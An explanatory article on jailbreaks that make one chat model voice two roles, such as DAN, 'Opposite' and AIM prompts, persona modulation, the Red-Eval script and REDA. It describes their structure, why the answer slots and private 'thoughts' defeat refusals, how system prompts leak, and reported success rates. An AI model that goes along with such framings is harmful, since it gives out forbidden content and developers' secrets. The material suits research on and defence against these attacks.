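# Jailbreaks that make a language model play two versions of itself

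## How chat models refuse, and what a two-role prompt asks of them

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give an answer that its safety training or other safeguards should prevent. People have built jailbreaks out of ciphers, rare languages, machine-generated gibberish and long conversations. In one family of jailbreaks, the prompt asks a single model to speak as two characters, often a rule-bound assistant and a second one free of the rules, or to write a whole conversation between speakers who want different things. The harmful request can keep the same wording it would have if someone asked it outright, but the model has to reply in more than one voice. Understanding why that could matter requires some idea of how a chat model answers and declines requests.

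### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If x stands for the text so far and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

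P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

So each token of a reply depends on everything before it, including what the model has already written in that reply. x is a single sequence, regardless of who wrote each part. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model internally has no separate categories for instructions and data, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

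The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes how language models are typically trained in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a huge amount of raw internet text, much of it of poor quality. The resulting base model will continue almost any text in a way that fits its beginning. It will complete a half-written recipe, and it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, as on an exam paper. Supervised fine-tuning then repeats the prediction task on a much smaller set of carefully written assistant replies. After that, people compare different replies, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards replies that earn a high reward.

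Chat models learn to refuse in the later stages of training, because some of the example and preferred replies decline the request. A refusal is therefore predicted text like any other. Training has made its opening words very probable after certain kinds of request, and the model continues from those words. Many services also run a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them, but the chat model's own refusals don't involve it.

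### The chat format

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string with markers in it, although on a screen it looks like an exchange between two parties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a web browser. Other providers often have no separate developer role, so the application's builder writes the system message. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) explains that this message holds standing instructions about identity, behaviour and limits, which the end user normally never sees.

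*Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) prints a typical chat template. One marker opens the system message and another closes it. The same pair, with a different role name, encloses the user's turn. Another marker then opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. The markers just before the reply are called the assistant-start tokens. In a reasoning mode, the model first writes out intermediate thinking between two further markers. To switch the thinking off, the template supplies the closing marker straight after the opening one, so the thinking section is already closed when the model starts writing. In the notation above, x is everything up to the start of the reply, and y is the reply.

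OpenAI trains its models to play only one participant in these conversations, the assistant. The roles also determine whose instructions take priority. In OpenAI's ordering, fixed "root" rules come first, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. The assistant's own earlier messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority. In one of the document's examples, a developer sets up a bot to sell cars from a catalogue at approved prices. When a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, the bot should politely refuse.

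However, the markers are only tokens too, and a model has other clues to who is speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes structure-based tracking, which uses the markers around a message, from content-based tracking, which uses its style and meaning. For instance, a short instruction probably came from a user. The two normally agree. When they conflict, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) find in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models tend to go by style, and that text that sounds like a given role gains that role's authority. Application developers can also insert assistant turns that the model never wrote, for ordinary reasons such as showing it examples of a good answer.

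### Refusing some things and playing many parts

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides a model's rules into hard rules, which neither users nor application developers can override, and defaults, which they can. A hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb. By default, the model also shouldn't be abusive, but it should generally comply when a user asks to be roasted.

Whether a chat model should refuse depends on more than the information in the answer. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but to give a shopkeeper a list of common methods to watch for. It admits that a thief could use the second answer too, and accepts that risk because the alternative is to withhold anything with a conceivable bad use. A model trained this way has to respond to how a request is worded, which the user controls.

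The person writing a prompt can ask the model to adopt a persona, a character with traits and a way of speaking. This is an ordinary and useful ability. Pre-training text is full of novels, plays, interviews and forum quarrels, and a model that could not keep two speakers apart would predict such text badly. Developers keep the ability on purpose. The *Model Spec* includes a maths tutor who gives a ninth-grader hints but withholds the solution, and a pirate who may swear because the user asked for a realistic one. A novelist needs a convincing murderer, a game studio may want an innkeeper who lies to the player, and a language teacher may want a dialogue between a customer who makes typical mistakes and a waiter who gently repeats the sentence correctly. The teacher's request requires one model to voice two people in one reply, but it is not an attack.

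OpenAI anticipated this weakness. Its document says that models should not let lower-level content change how they interpret higher-level rules, and gives attempts to confuse the assistant into playing a different persona as one example. It also treats disguised forbidden content, such as enciphered or translated text, the same as the undisguised content. These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision that mostly concerns teenagers, false premises and candour about a model's limits. Every edition describes how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully match the document, partly because no training process can cover every situation that arises in use.

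### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Writers on AI security often conflate jailbreaking with a related problem, prompt injection. The standard example of prompt injection involves a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve them for interview. Because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence, it may follow the hidden instruction. The recruiter did nothing wrong and never sees the attack. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and notes that it often harms the person using the system.

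Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who did much to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. On Willison's definitions, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a trusted prompt to untrusted text. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection*, 2025). NIST classes a jailbreak as a kind of "direct prompting attack", which the system's main user carries out. It uses "direct prompt injection" when that user's text works against the application designer's instructions, so one message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection.

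A two-role prompt is a jailbreak if the user wrote it to get a forbidden answer. It is prompt injection if it arrived inside a web page, email or file that the model was reading for someone else. Both are possible in principle, but the user typically writes the prompt.

### Two roles, one model

A two-version framing is a prompt that has one model voice two contrasting roles, at least one of which is presented as free of the usual rules. A simulated exchange is a conversation with several turns or speakers that a single prompt either contains or asks one model to write. A two-version framing does not need an exchange, since the prompt can ask for two answers to one question in voices that never address each other. A long invented transcript between a user and an assistant is a simulated exchange, but it may not be a two-version framing because it may contain only one assistant. In both, the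 persona, scenario and instructions form a wrapper around the request, which stays the same. A wrapper that works for many different harmful requests is a universal jailbreak.

Both arrangements use a single model, though descriptions of "an attacker and a defender" can suggest otherwise. Other set-ups do use several models. NIST describes automated red teaming (red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults), in which an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them and a third model judges the answers. The attacker receives only the target's answers, so if the target holds a secret, the attacker has to extract it.

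When one model writes both sides, the attacker doesn't have to extract a secret from the defender. The same weights produce both characters' lines from the same input x, so any secret in x is available for either character's next word. The defender has only the model's existing instructions and training, plus a few words of description in the prompt. It resists as much as the model predicts such a character would.

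### The shop's discount code

Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot on another company's model. In the system message, the shop's developer tells the bot to help with orders, be friendly, recognise the staff discount code when an employee enters it, and never reveal the code to customers. The message contains the code because the bot could not otherwise recognise it.

When a customer asks for the code, the text before the reply consists of the system message, the question and the assistant-start tokens. Training has made a polite refusal by far the most likely continuation. The model writes that it cannot share the code, perhaps mentions a seasonal sale, and produces the end-of-turn marker, and under any interpretation these words are the assistant's.

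The customer then asks for a short comic scene in which a shopper asks two versions of the shop's bot for the code. The first version is strict, and the second is so careless that it reveals everything. Both the earlier refusal and the code are still in the context.

The model must now predict a script. The strict clerk's line is easy to predict because it closely resembles the earlier refusal. In the ordinary reply, that refusal led to the end of the turn, but here it leads to the other clerk's cue. Once the model has written the second clerk's name, the next token has to follow a description of someone who blurts things out, a question that invites blurting, and a system message that contains the code. The code is a plausible continuation of the scene but an implausible thing for this shop's assistant to write to a customer, and both considerations affect which token the model produces.

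Although the careless clerk would say the code in the story, the chat format would attribute the words to the assistant, because every line of the scene comes after the assistant-start tokens. The distinction doesn't matter to the shop, since the customer can use the code at the checkout whichever character said it. Revealing the code would also break OpenAI's rules, because a user's instruction doesn't apply where it conflicts with the letter or intent of a developer's, and the developer intended to keep the code from customers. The model can still write the scene. For example, the careless clerk can start reading the code aloud and drop the slip of paper down a grating, or proudly announce a code that does not exist.

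The example is milder than a real jailbreak in one important way, because the shop's rule and the secret are both in the system message. With a request for weapon instructions, the prohibition comes from training and the knowledge is in the model's weights. OpenAI also places such prohibitions at the very top of its ordering, so they should be harder to overcome. System messages leak for many reasons. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset, and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* found that roughly that share of models did so. If the careless clerk did give away the code, that alone would be poor evidence that the second character was responsible. One would need to know how often the same bot reveals it when asked bluntly several times, or when given a scene with only one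 clerk.

### Counting successes

Researchers measure such differences with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when the attack is applied. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The rates were between 0 and 4 per cent for the bare requests and for standard jailbreaks, the latter as scored in OpenAI's own documentation. The paper's new attack raised the rates to between 17 and over 80 per cent, depending on the model. A rate therefore applies to a particular model, attack and set of requests, and a low one is little evidence of how the model will respond to a new attack.

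It also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful compliance. For the discount code, a judge only has to check whether the right string of characters appears, but harmful requests seldom have a single right answer. A careless character may promise everything in a menacing voice and then supply two paragraphs of nonsense, much like the clerk with the invented code. A judge who goes by tone will count that reply as a success, while one who checks the substance will not. Two-role prompts produce many such replies, which makes them more exposed than most to the scoring problems that affect all these benchmarks.

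## The assistant and its unrestricted double

The best-known jailbreaks of this family put two characters in one reply, like the two clerks in the customer's comic scene, but with hardly any story. The model answers a question once as itself and once as a double that has no rules. Users came up with these jailbreaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late November 2022.

### "Do Anything Now"

In December 2022 a 22-year-old college student, identified only as Walker in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), posted a prompt on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Other users had been getting the chatbot to imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl", and Walker wanted to know how strict its restrictions were. The prompt told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI that didn't have to follow the usual rules. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0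 Jailbreak* dates the first such post to 15 December but credits a different user.

DAN named the CIA as President Kennedy's killer and predicted, to the minute, when AI would become too clever for people to control. ChatGPT normally declined to speculate like this. But the DAN prompt gave the model no new information about either subject, and much of what early users got from it was confident guesswork.

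Within days the prompt stopped working for some people. They suspected that OpenAI, which was updating the model weekly, had blocked it, but the company declined to comment on DAN. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered each new version. Walker told the Post that asking ChatGPT to "pretend" eventually stopped being enough. DAN 5.0, which a user posted on 4 February 2023, added a game in which the character started with 35 points, lost some for each refusal and would cease to exist at zero. Users could not carry out this threat, but many reported that it worked. The Post, drawing on Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explained that a death threat in a text is plausibly followed by someone getting scared and complying. Vice records two more versions on 7 February, DAN 6.0 and a "Simple DAN".

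CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) describes prompts that produced two responses, one as GPT and one as DAN. When CNBC asked why Donald Trump was a good role model, ChatGPT declined to be subjective about politicians, while DAN praised his record. DAN also wrote a violent haiku that ChatGPT would not. But when CNBC asked for more violence, it got a refusal, and after a few questions the ordinary assistant seemed to take over again. CNBC judged that the trick worked "sporadically at best". Vice's reporters got refusals that included the words "even as DAN", and DAN 5.0's creator admitted in a post quoted by Futurism that overly obvious requests made ChatGPT drop the role.

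DAN 6.0's author told Vice that the prompt was partly meant to expose political bias in ChatGPT. In April, Fortune (2023) profiled Alex Albert, a computer science student who wrote many jailbreaks and treated refusals as puzzles to solve. The website Jailbreak Chat collected the prompts and let users vote on which ones worked.

### What each part does

A fully developed prompt of this kind has four parts: a named second identity, a contrast between it and the normal assistant, a separate place for each to answer, and a demand to stay in character. Each part changes what text is likely to come next.

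A character's description matters much more than its name, which is mainly a label. As in a script, the name at the start of a line shows whose words follow, and so whose way of speaking the line should use. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts and altered the most effective one piece by piece. That prompt, known as AIM, has a character called Niccolo Machiavelli put questions to an amoral chatbot. Renaming the chatbot made little difference to the success rate on requests for misinformation. Renaming the questioner lowered it slightly more, perhaps because "Machiavelli" already suggests indifference to morality. Deleting the words that describe the chatbot as immoral cut the success rate by almost half, as did deleting the insistence that it never refuses.

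A prompt can easily describe the double as whatever the assistant is not. If the assistant would decline a request, the double is then supposed to answer it, and the user doesn't have to argue that the request is acceptable. Some researchers also think that training a well-behaved character makes its opposite easier to evoke, but the convenience of this format doesn't depend on that. Defining the double by contrast can also work against the attacker, because the opposite of a careful answer may be a rude or false one, which is little use to someone who wanted the information.

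The slots matter because a refusal normally ends the reply, as it did at the shop. With x again standing for the text before the reply, let r be the words in the assistant's slot and d the words in the double's. Leaving out the labels, the probability of the whole reply is

P(r, d | x) = P(r | x) × P(d | x, r)

If a model refuses a certain request 98 times in 100, at most two ordinary replies in 100 can contain the answer. In the two-slot layout, the model can refuse just as reliably in the assistant's slot, r, without limiting how often it complies in the double's slot, d. The layout makes the double's label a far more likely next token after r than the end of the turn.

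The double may still not answer. The text that d depends on includes the refusal in r, which makes another refusal more likely because a single reply tends to keep to one attitude. The instruction to contrast the two answers makes another refusal less likely. The balance presumably varies with the model and the request, which would fit CNBC's inconsistent results. The model can also decline the whole exercise and write neither answer.

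The demand to stay in character mostly affects later turns, when the model may drift back to its usual voice. Under this demand, each lapse breaks the script's rules, and the user can point that out in a few words. The points game in DAN 5.0 works the same way but also keeps score. In one early screenshot, ChatGPT ended its own answer with "Stay in character!", so the reminder had become part of the text it was predicting.

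Yu and colleagues' deletions support the claims here about names, descriptions and the ban on refusing, but they do not test the slots, because AIM answers only once. The claim about the slots is based on how models generate text. A direct test would compare the same double with and without the assistant's answer before it. This would be easier than running the same test on scripts in which an attacker presses a defender, because the assistant and its double need not address each other.

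### Prompts collected in the wild

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest early study of these prompts. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Many were so close in meaning to harmless role-play requests that a filter based on meaning would struggle to tell them apart.

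To sort the jailbreaks, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and ran an algorithm that finds densely linked groups. It found 131 "communities" of similar prompts. In all, 803 user accounts had shared at least one jailbreak, most of them only once. The 11 largest communities include "Basic", which holds the original DAN and its close variants, and "Opposite", in which one role answers normally and another always contradicts it. "Opposite" is the plainest form of the two-version framing, and its prompts circulated from January to August 2023.

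Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each of the 11 families and combined them with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy disallowed. They tried every combination five times on each model, for 107,250 samples per model. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of botnets would not count if the question asked how to build one.

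On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the attack success rate averaged 69 per cent over all 55 prompts. But the model answered 41 per cent of the questions without a wrapper, because the set included legal opinions, financial advice and political campaigning, which it seldom refused. The wrappers raised the rate from 5 to 52 per cent for illegal activity and from under 1 to 63 per cent for fraud. For political lobbying the rate fell from 97 to 90 per cent, since some wrappers made the model decline requests it would otherwise have answered. The prompts also varied widely in effectiveness, and five of them exceeded 95 per cent on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

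An automated scorer also rated more than 13 per cent of the replies to "Opposite" prompts as toxic, compared with 0.01 per cent for "Basic" prompts. The researchers attributed this to instructions to swear or to disparage ChatGPT's original reply. Such instructions can readily change the tone of a reply, whether or not they change its substance.

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and found much lower success rates than Shen and colleagues did. Prompts that have the model imitate another AI, a category that includes an "opposite mode", made up nearly half their collection and succeeded 27 per cent of the time. Rates across all categories ranged from 20 to 29 per cent. These rates were lower even though Yu and colleagues used a more generous standard, counting anything short of an outright refusal as a success. This is probably because they tested a whole collection,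 including prompts that rarely worked, while Shen and colleagues sampled the most widely copied families, and because their questions included fewer that a model would answer anyway. Neither study's figure should be read as the general success rate of such prompts in 2023.

How long the prompts survived depends on what one means by surviving. Families with fewer than nine members, about nine in ten of the total, circulated for an average of 42 days, and the bigger ones for 208. The oldest of the five most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. But a prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working, so Shen and colleagues also ran the same tests on three successive versions of GPT-3.5:

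| Version of GPT-3.5 | No wrapper | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | nearly 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The November version answered questions without jailbreak prompts as often as before, so it had not become stricter overall, but it responded differently to the prompts. When the researchers used prompts that no longer worked to ask for the sum of one and one, the model still refused. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. The safeguard seems to have depended heavily on wording, because random typos in 5 per cent of the words brought the best result back up to 78 per cent.

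### Personas written by a model

*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DAN and other early role-play jailbreaks as creative but laborious and hard to scale. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, removed most of this work. Their method is to find a character who would naturally go along with a particular request, such as a propagandist for a question about spreading opinions, and steer the model into that role, without a normal assistant answering alongside it.

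The researchers listed 43 categories of content that providers block. They used GPT-4 to write one instruction for each category, then invent five suitable personas per instruction and three prompts per persona. The target model answered each prompt three times, which gave 45 replies per category and 1,935 in total. Each category took less than ten minutes and cost under three dollars. The researchers estimated that a person working by hand needed one to four hours for a successful attack.

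Another copy of GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful. It classified 0.23 per cent of GPT-4's replies as harmful without a persona and 42.48 per cent with one. The same prompts, though written for GPT-4, raised the rate from 1.40 to 61.03 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2 and from 0.23 to 35.92 per cent on Vicuna-33B, an open model. In a check against 300 replies labelled by hand, the judge was usually right when it labelled a reply harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher.

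A harmless answer keeps the baseline down just as a refusal does. One of the instructions, for example, asks the model to describe the roles of men and women in society, which GPT-4 can do harmlessly. Part of the rise therefore comes from a bigoted character giving a bigoted answer to an innocent question, rather than from the model complying with a request it had refused. The most affected categories fit this reading. Across the three models, the persona prompts produced xenophobic content 96 per cent of the time, and sexism and disinformation over 80 per cent. When a person adjusted the prompts and continued the conversation, the researchers also obtained instructions for making drugs and bombs, but they present these as examples and give no rate.

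### The old prompts on later models

All of these rates come from 2023 models, and the best-known prompts have since become less effective. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) noticed this in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* while measuring how accurately models label text. Between December 2023 and January 2024, they wrapped harmless questions, about grammar or the mood of a film review, in the two prompts with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat: AIM and one that had the model simulate a "developer mode". The November version of GPT-3.5 gave invalid replies about 90 per cent of the time, mostly stock refusals, and its accuracy fell from 79 per cent to 6 per cent with one prompt and 4 per cent with the other. They suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to reject these particular prompts. A third prompt, which asks for an evil confidant, drew few invalid replies, so any such training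 did not cover every unrestricted persona.

In such cases the model refuses before answering as either version. This works well against a prompt that thousands of people paste in unchanged, but it also blocks innocent questions placed in the same prompt, and a reworded version may get through.

Later models vary widely in how they respond to DAN-style prompts. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one such prompt among several ways to reverse the personality that a developer had assigned to a model. Their score runs from 0, for no shift in the intended direction on a personality questionnaire, to 100, for a complete reversal. On one standard questionnaire, the DAN-style prompt scored 0 on GPT-4o, 32 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 74 on o3-mini and 92 on DeepSeek-V3. Other attacks scored around 90 on GPT-4o, so it resisted this prompt in particular,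 unlike o3-mini, which is also from OpenAI. These scores don't measure compliance with harmful requests, and a model that claims to be disagreeable may still decline to help with a crime.

There is little evidence on how well the old jailbreak phrases work on ChatGPT in 2026. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested the public website between March and May with requests for help with surveillance. In the pilot stage, ChatGPT often refused prompts that used well-known phrases, such as the announcement of a developer mode, though the study gives no count. Hussain and Vincent dropped these phrases and kept the strategies that worked, so the study provides little evidence on how newer two-role prompts perform on current models. In the main test, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain-language requests that used no jailbreak. For some requests, a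 well-known jailbreak phrase may now work less well than asking directly.

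## An attacker and a defender written by the same model

DAN and the ordinary assistant both answer the user and never speak to each other. Other prompts have the two characters talk to each other, and one asks for something harmful. The harmful request becomes a line in a script, where a question from one character is naturally followed by an answer from the other. The answer depends on how the prompt describes the second character, for example as eager to help or determined to resist.

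### A harmful questioner and an obliging responder

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) introduces Red-Eval, a test built around a conversation between two agents. Red-LM asks harmful questions, and Base-LM helps without regard for safety. The prompt contains instructions, a sample exchange, and then the test question as Red-LM's next line. It stops where Base-LM's answer should begin, and the model under test continues from there. Following the sample, the model first writes Base-LM's private thoughts about how to make the answer more useful, then Base-LM's reply to Red-LM.

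So the tested model plays only one of the two parts, Base-LM, and the researchers write the questioner's line. Base-LM is hardly a defender, since the prompt describes a character that doesn't refuse. In the discount code example, this would be a scene with the thief and the careless clerk but without the strict clerk.

The researchers used 200 questions from an earlier study, which had generated them with an older OpenAI model to be racist, stereotypical, sexist, illegal, toxic or harmful. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful, and in a check on 400 answers its labels matched those of three human experts more than 98 per cent of the time. For comparison, the researchers also asked the questions with no wrapper, and with a short added request to think step by step, which the earlier study had found could draw out harmful answers by itself. These are the results for the two commercial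 models and three of the open ones:

| Model | No wrapper | "Step by step" | Red-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 65.1% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0.5% | 72.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.7% | 49.0% | 83.5% |
| StableBeluga-13B | 2.6% | 63.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 72.2% | 86.0% | 89.6% |

Red-Eval averaged 86 per cent across eight open models. That average is less informative than it looks, because three of the eight were versions of Vicuna-7B that the researchers had fine-tuned, and the Llama 2 model answered most of the questions without any wrapper. The step-by-step request, which has no characters, reached 47 to 86 per cent on the open models. The dialogue made by far the most difference on GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which had refused almost everything else. The researchers repeated the test on these two models with 1,960 further questions and got similar rates, 61 and 73 per cent.

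The published rates for the commercial models exclude questions blocked by the provider's content policy. For GPT-4, about 34 of the 200 questions were blocked, and 108 of the remaining 166 or so produced harmful answers, a rate of 65 per cent. Counting all 200 questions gives 54 per cent for GPT-4 and 61.5 per cent for ChatGPT. The published rates are a better guide to how the model responds to questions that reach it, while the rates for all 200 questions are a better guide to what an attacker would have obtained from the service.

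The judge agreed closely with human experts, so probably few of the answers were harmless, but some may have been of little practical use. For a sexist or stereotypical question, a nasty opinion is enough to count as harmful. The paper prints clipped answers to one question about a crime, and they consist largely of advice familiar from police dramas.

### The responder's private thoughts

Bhardwaj and Poria regard Base-LM's thoughts as a key part of the prompt. When they removed them and reran the test, GPT-4's rate over all 200 questions fell from 54 to 32 per cent, and ChatGPT's from 61.5 to 55 per cent.

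As with the two slots in a DAN prompt, what the model writes first affects what it writes next. A refusal normally comes in the first few words of a reply. In Red-Eval, those words belong to the character's thoughts, which the sample has shown being used to plan an answer, so a refusal would be out of place there. By the time the model reaches the spoken answer, it has already written a plan to answer in full, and a refusal would no longer fit.

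More recent work on prompt injection offers a loose parallel. In August 2026 Willison described a paper in which models were much more likely to follow instructions that appeared in their own reasoning. But those instructions were in the model's real thinking section, whereas Base-LM's thoughts are ordinary reply text labeled as thoughts, so a model could treat the two quite differently.

The experiment supports a weaker claim than the researchers make. The thoughts added 44 harmful answers on GPT-4, which is a large effect, but only 13 on ChatGPT, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Without the thoughts, the rest of the prompt still raised the share of harmful answers from zero to almost a third on GPT-4 and more than half on ChatGPT. The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the thoughts matters. They might work because their content is encouraging, or only because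 they delay the answer. Having Base-LM first consider whether it should answer would help separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't test this.

They also didn't test the obliging responder without the harmful questioner. This is the most important comparison for prompts with opposed roles, because Base-LM might have answered just as readily if the user had asked the question. Yu and colleagues' experiments with the AIM prompt suggest that the responder's description accounts for most of the jailbreak's effect.

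Small changes to the script affected the models differently. When the researchers used a more elaborate sample answer and added an instruction to write at length, the attack's success rate fell from 65 to 37 per cent on GPT-4, rose by less than one point on ChatGPT, and barely changed on average for the open models. A single script is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable a model is to scripts in general. Red-Eval still succeeded much more often than a well-known attack that adds a string of machine-generated gibberish to the request. On 388 other harmful requests, the gibberish succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and 29.5 per cent on ChatGPT, while Red-Eval succeeded 59.6 and 75.5 per cent of the time.

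### When the model writes both parts

Bhardwaj and Poria also had ChatGPT write whole conversations, including the attacker's lines, to collect training data. They first had it write harmful questions for a Red-LM to ask, with a new one at every turn. This worked for 98 of the 100 subjects they tried. The exceptions were chemistry and political philosophy, where ten attempts did not yield the 20 questions they wanted because ChatGPT either raised a content warning or wrote too few.

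ChatGPT then wrote up to five conversations about each question. This time the prompt described Base-LM as an ethical bot and gave the private thoughts to Red-LM, which used them to analyze each answer and plan a less direct approach for its next turn. This produced 9,536 conversations of about seven exchanges each. Here one model wrote both the attacker and the defender. The researchers describe the defender's replies as generally safe and helpful, but don't report how many were.

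A script like this even gives the defender, Base-LM, an advantage that no real target has. Red-LM's thoughts are private in the story, but they are part of the text the model uses to predict Base-LM's next line, so Base-LM's replies can depend on a plan it isn't supposed to know about.

The researchers next used the Red-Eval prompt to replace Base-LM's replies in these conversations with harmful ones. They obtained 7,356 conversations in the right format, covering 1,890 of the 1,960 questions. The model, the two names and the questions stayed the same. Base-LM's description changed and the private thoughts moved from the attacker to the responder, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. But having two opposed voices was clearly not enough to undo ChatGPT's refusals; the responder also had to be someone who would answer.

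The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on the safe conversations and ordinary helpful dialogue. They counted only the responder's lines when adjusting the model, so that it would learn the defender's part and not the attacker's. Red-Eval's success rate on the model fell from 87.5 to 76.5 per cent. On a second version, which they also trained to make the harmful replies less likely, the rate was 85.5 per cent. They attribute the smaller drop to unstable training. These gains were modest and came from a fixed set of examples, whereas in self-play training the attacks change as the model learns.

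### An attack presented as defence

In *Jailbreaking?*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reverse the roles. Their attack, REDA (Reverse Embedded Defense Attack), gives the model the defender's job. The prompt asks for a document that explains a danger, illustrates it and then sets out countermeasures. The attacker wants the explanation and ignores the countermeasures.

The shop's customer could do something similar by asking the bot for a notice that warns staff never to give away the discount code, with a realistic example of a clerk who does. If the clerk in the example reads out the real code, the customer learns it, even though the notice gives sound advice.

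No character in a REDA prompt claims to be free of the rules, so strictly speaking it is not a two-version framing. The conflict is between the document's stated purpose and part of its contents, which makes the prompt difficult to train against. People who protect others do need to know about threats, as does the shopkeeper in OpenAI's example. A warning often differs from a set of instructions only in how much detail it gives, and a REDA prompt is written to get that detail.

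Zheng and colleagues tested REDA on seven models, using 120 harmful questions and one query per question. Its success rate ranged from 84 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B to 99 per cent on the Chinese commercial model Spark Max, and was 98 per cent on GPT-3.5. The result for Qwen2-7B is perhaps the most interesting, because REDA succeeded 91 per cent of the time, while three of the four other attacks in the comparison succeeded between 0 and 13 per cent of the time and the fourth 51 per cent. Evidently, training that makes a model resist several kinds of jailbreak does not necessarily protect it against this one. However, none of the seven models is recent, and the open ones are small.

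Before scoring each reply, the researchers cut off the countermeasures and everything after them. The reply counted as a success only if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases and a separate classifier found it harmful. Cutting the reply seems right, since anyone who wants the harmful part can do the same. But the test doesn't measure how a safety classifier in a live service would rate the whole document, in which the harmful passage is surrounded by good advice.

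It is less clear why this works. Zheng and colleagues write that the target model believes it is carrying out a defensive task. As evidence, they show which ten words of a prompt received the most attention, a measure of how heavily the model draws on each earlier word when computing the next one. Most of these words concern advice and prevention. This shows that the defensive wording had some influence on the model's computation, but not that the model mistook the purpose of the request.

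A simpler explanation doesn't require the model to believe anything. When a prompt asks for a safety briefing, the model is likely to begin one rather than a refusal, and each part of the requested outline then makes the content that belongs in it more likely. The prompts also included four worked examples in the same layout and reworded the request to sound less like a request. The near-total success rates came from this whole combination, so the defensive role may explain only part of them.

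ChatGPT wrote the REDA prompts from a template. The researchers say it cooperated readily because this task, too, looked like defensive work. ChatGPT was also one of the seven targets, so the same service was on both sides of that test, although the two sides did not converse.

A jailbreak reported in 2025 also presents the harmful text as something to avoid. It is one of two described in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publicises security flaws. The user asks the model how it should not reply to a request, then alternates between such questions and normal ones. As with the "Opposite" prompts of 2023, the same model produces both the proper reply and its forbidden counterpart, but here the counterpart is a bad example and needs no character to speak it. The notice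 lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's service as affected. It gives no success rates, calls the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", and adds that various vendors had changed their services to block them.

### Two copies that are really separate

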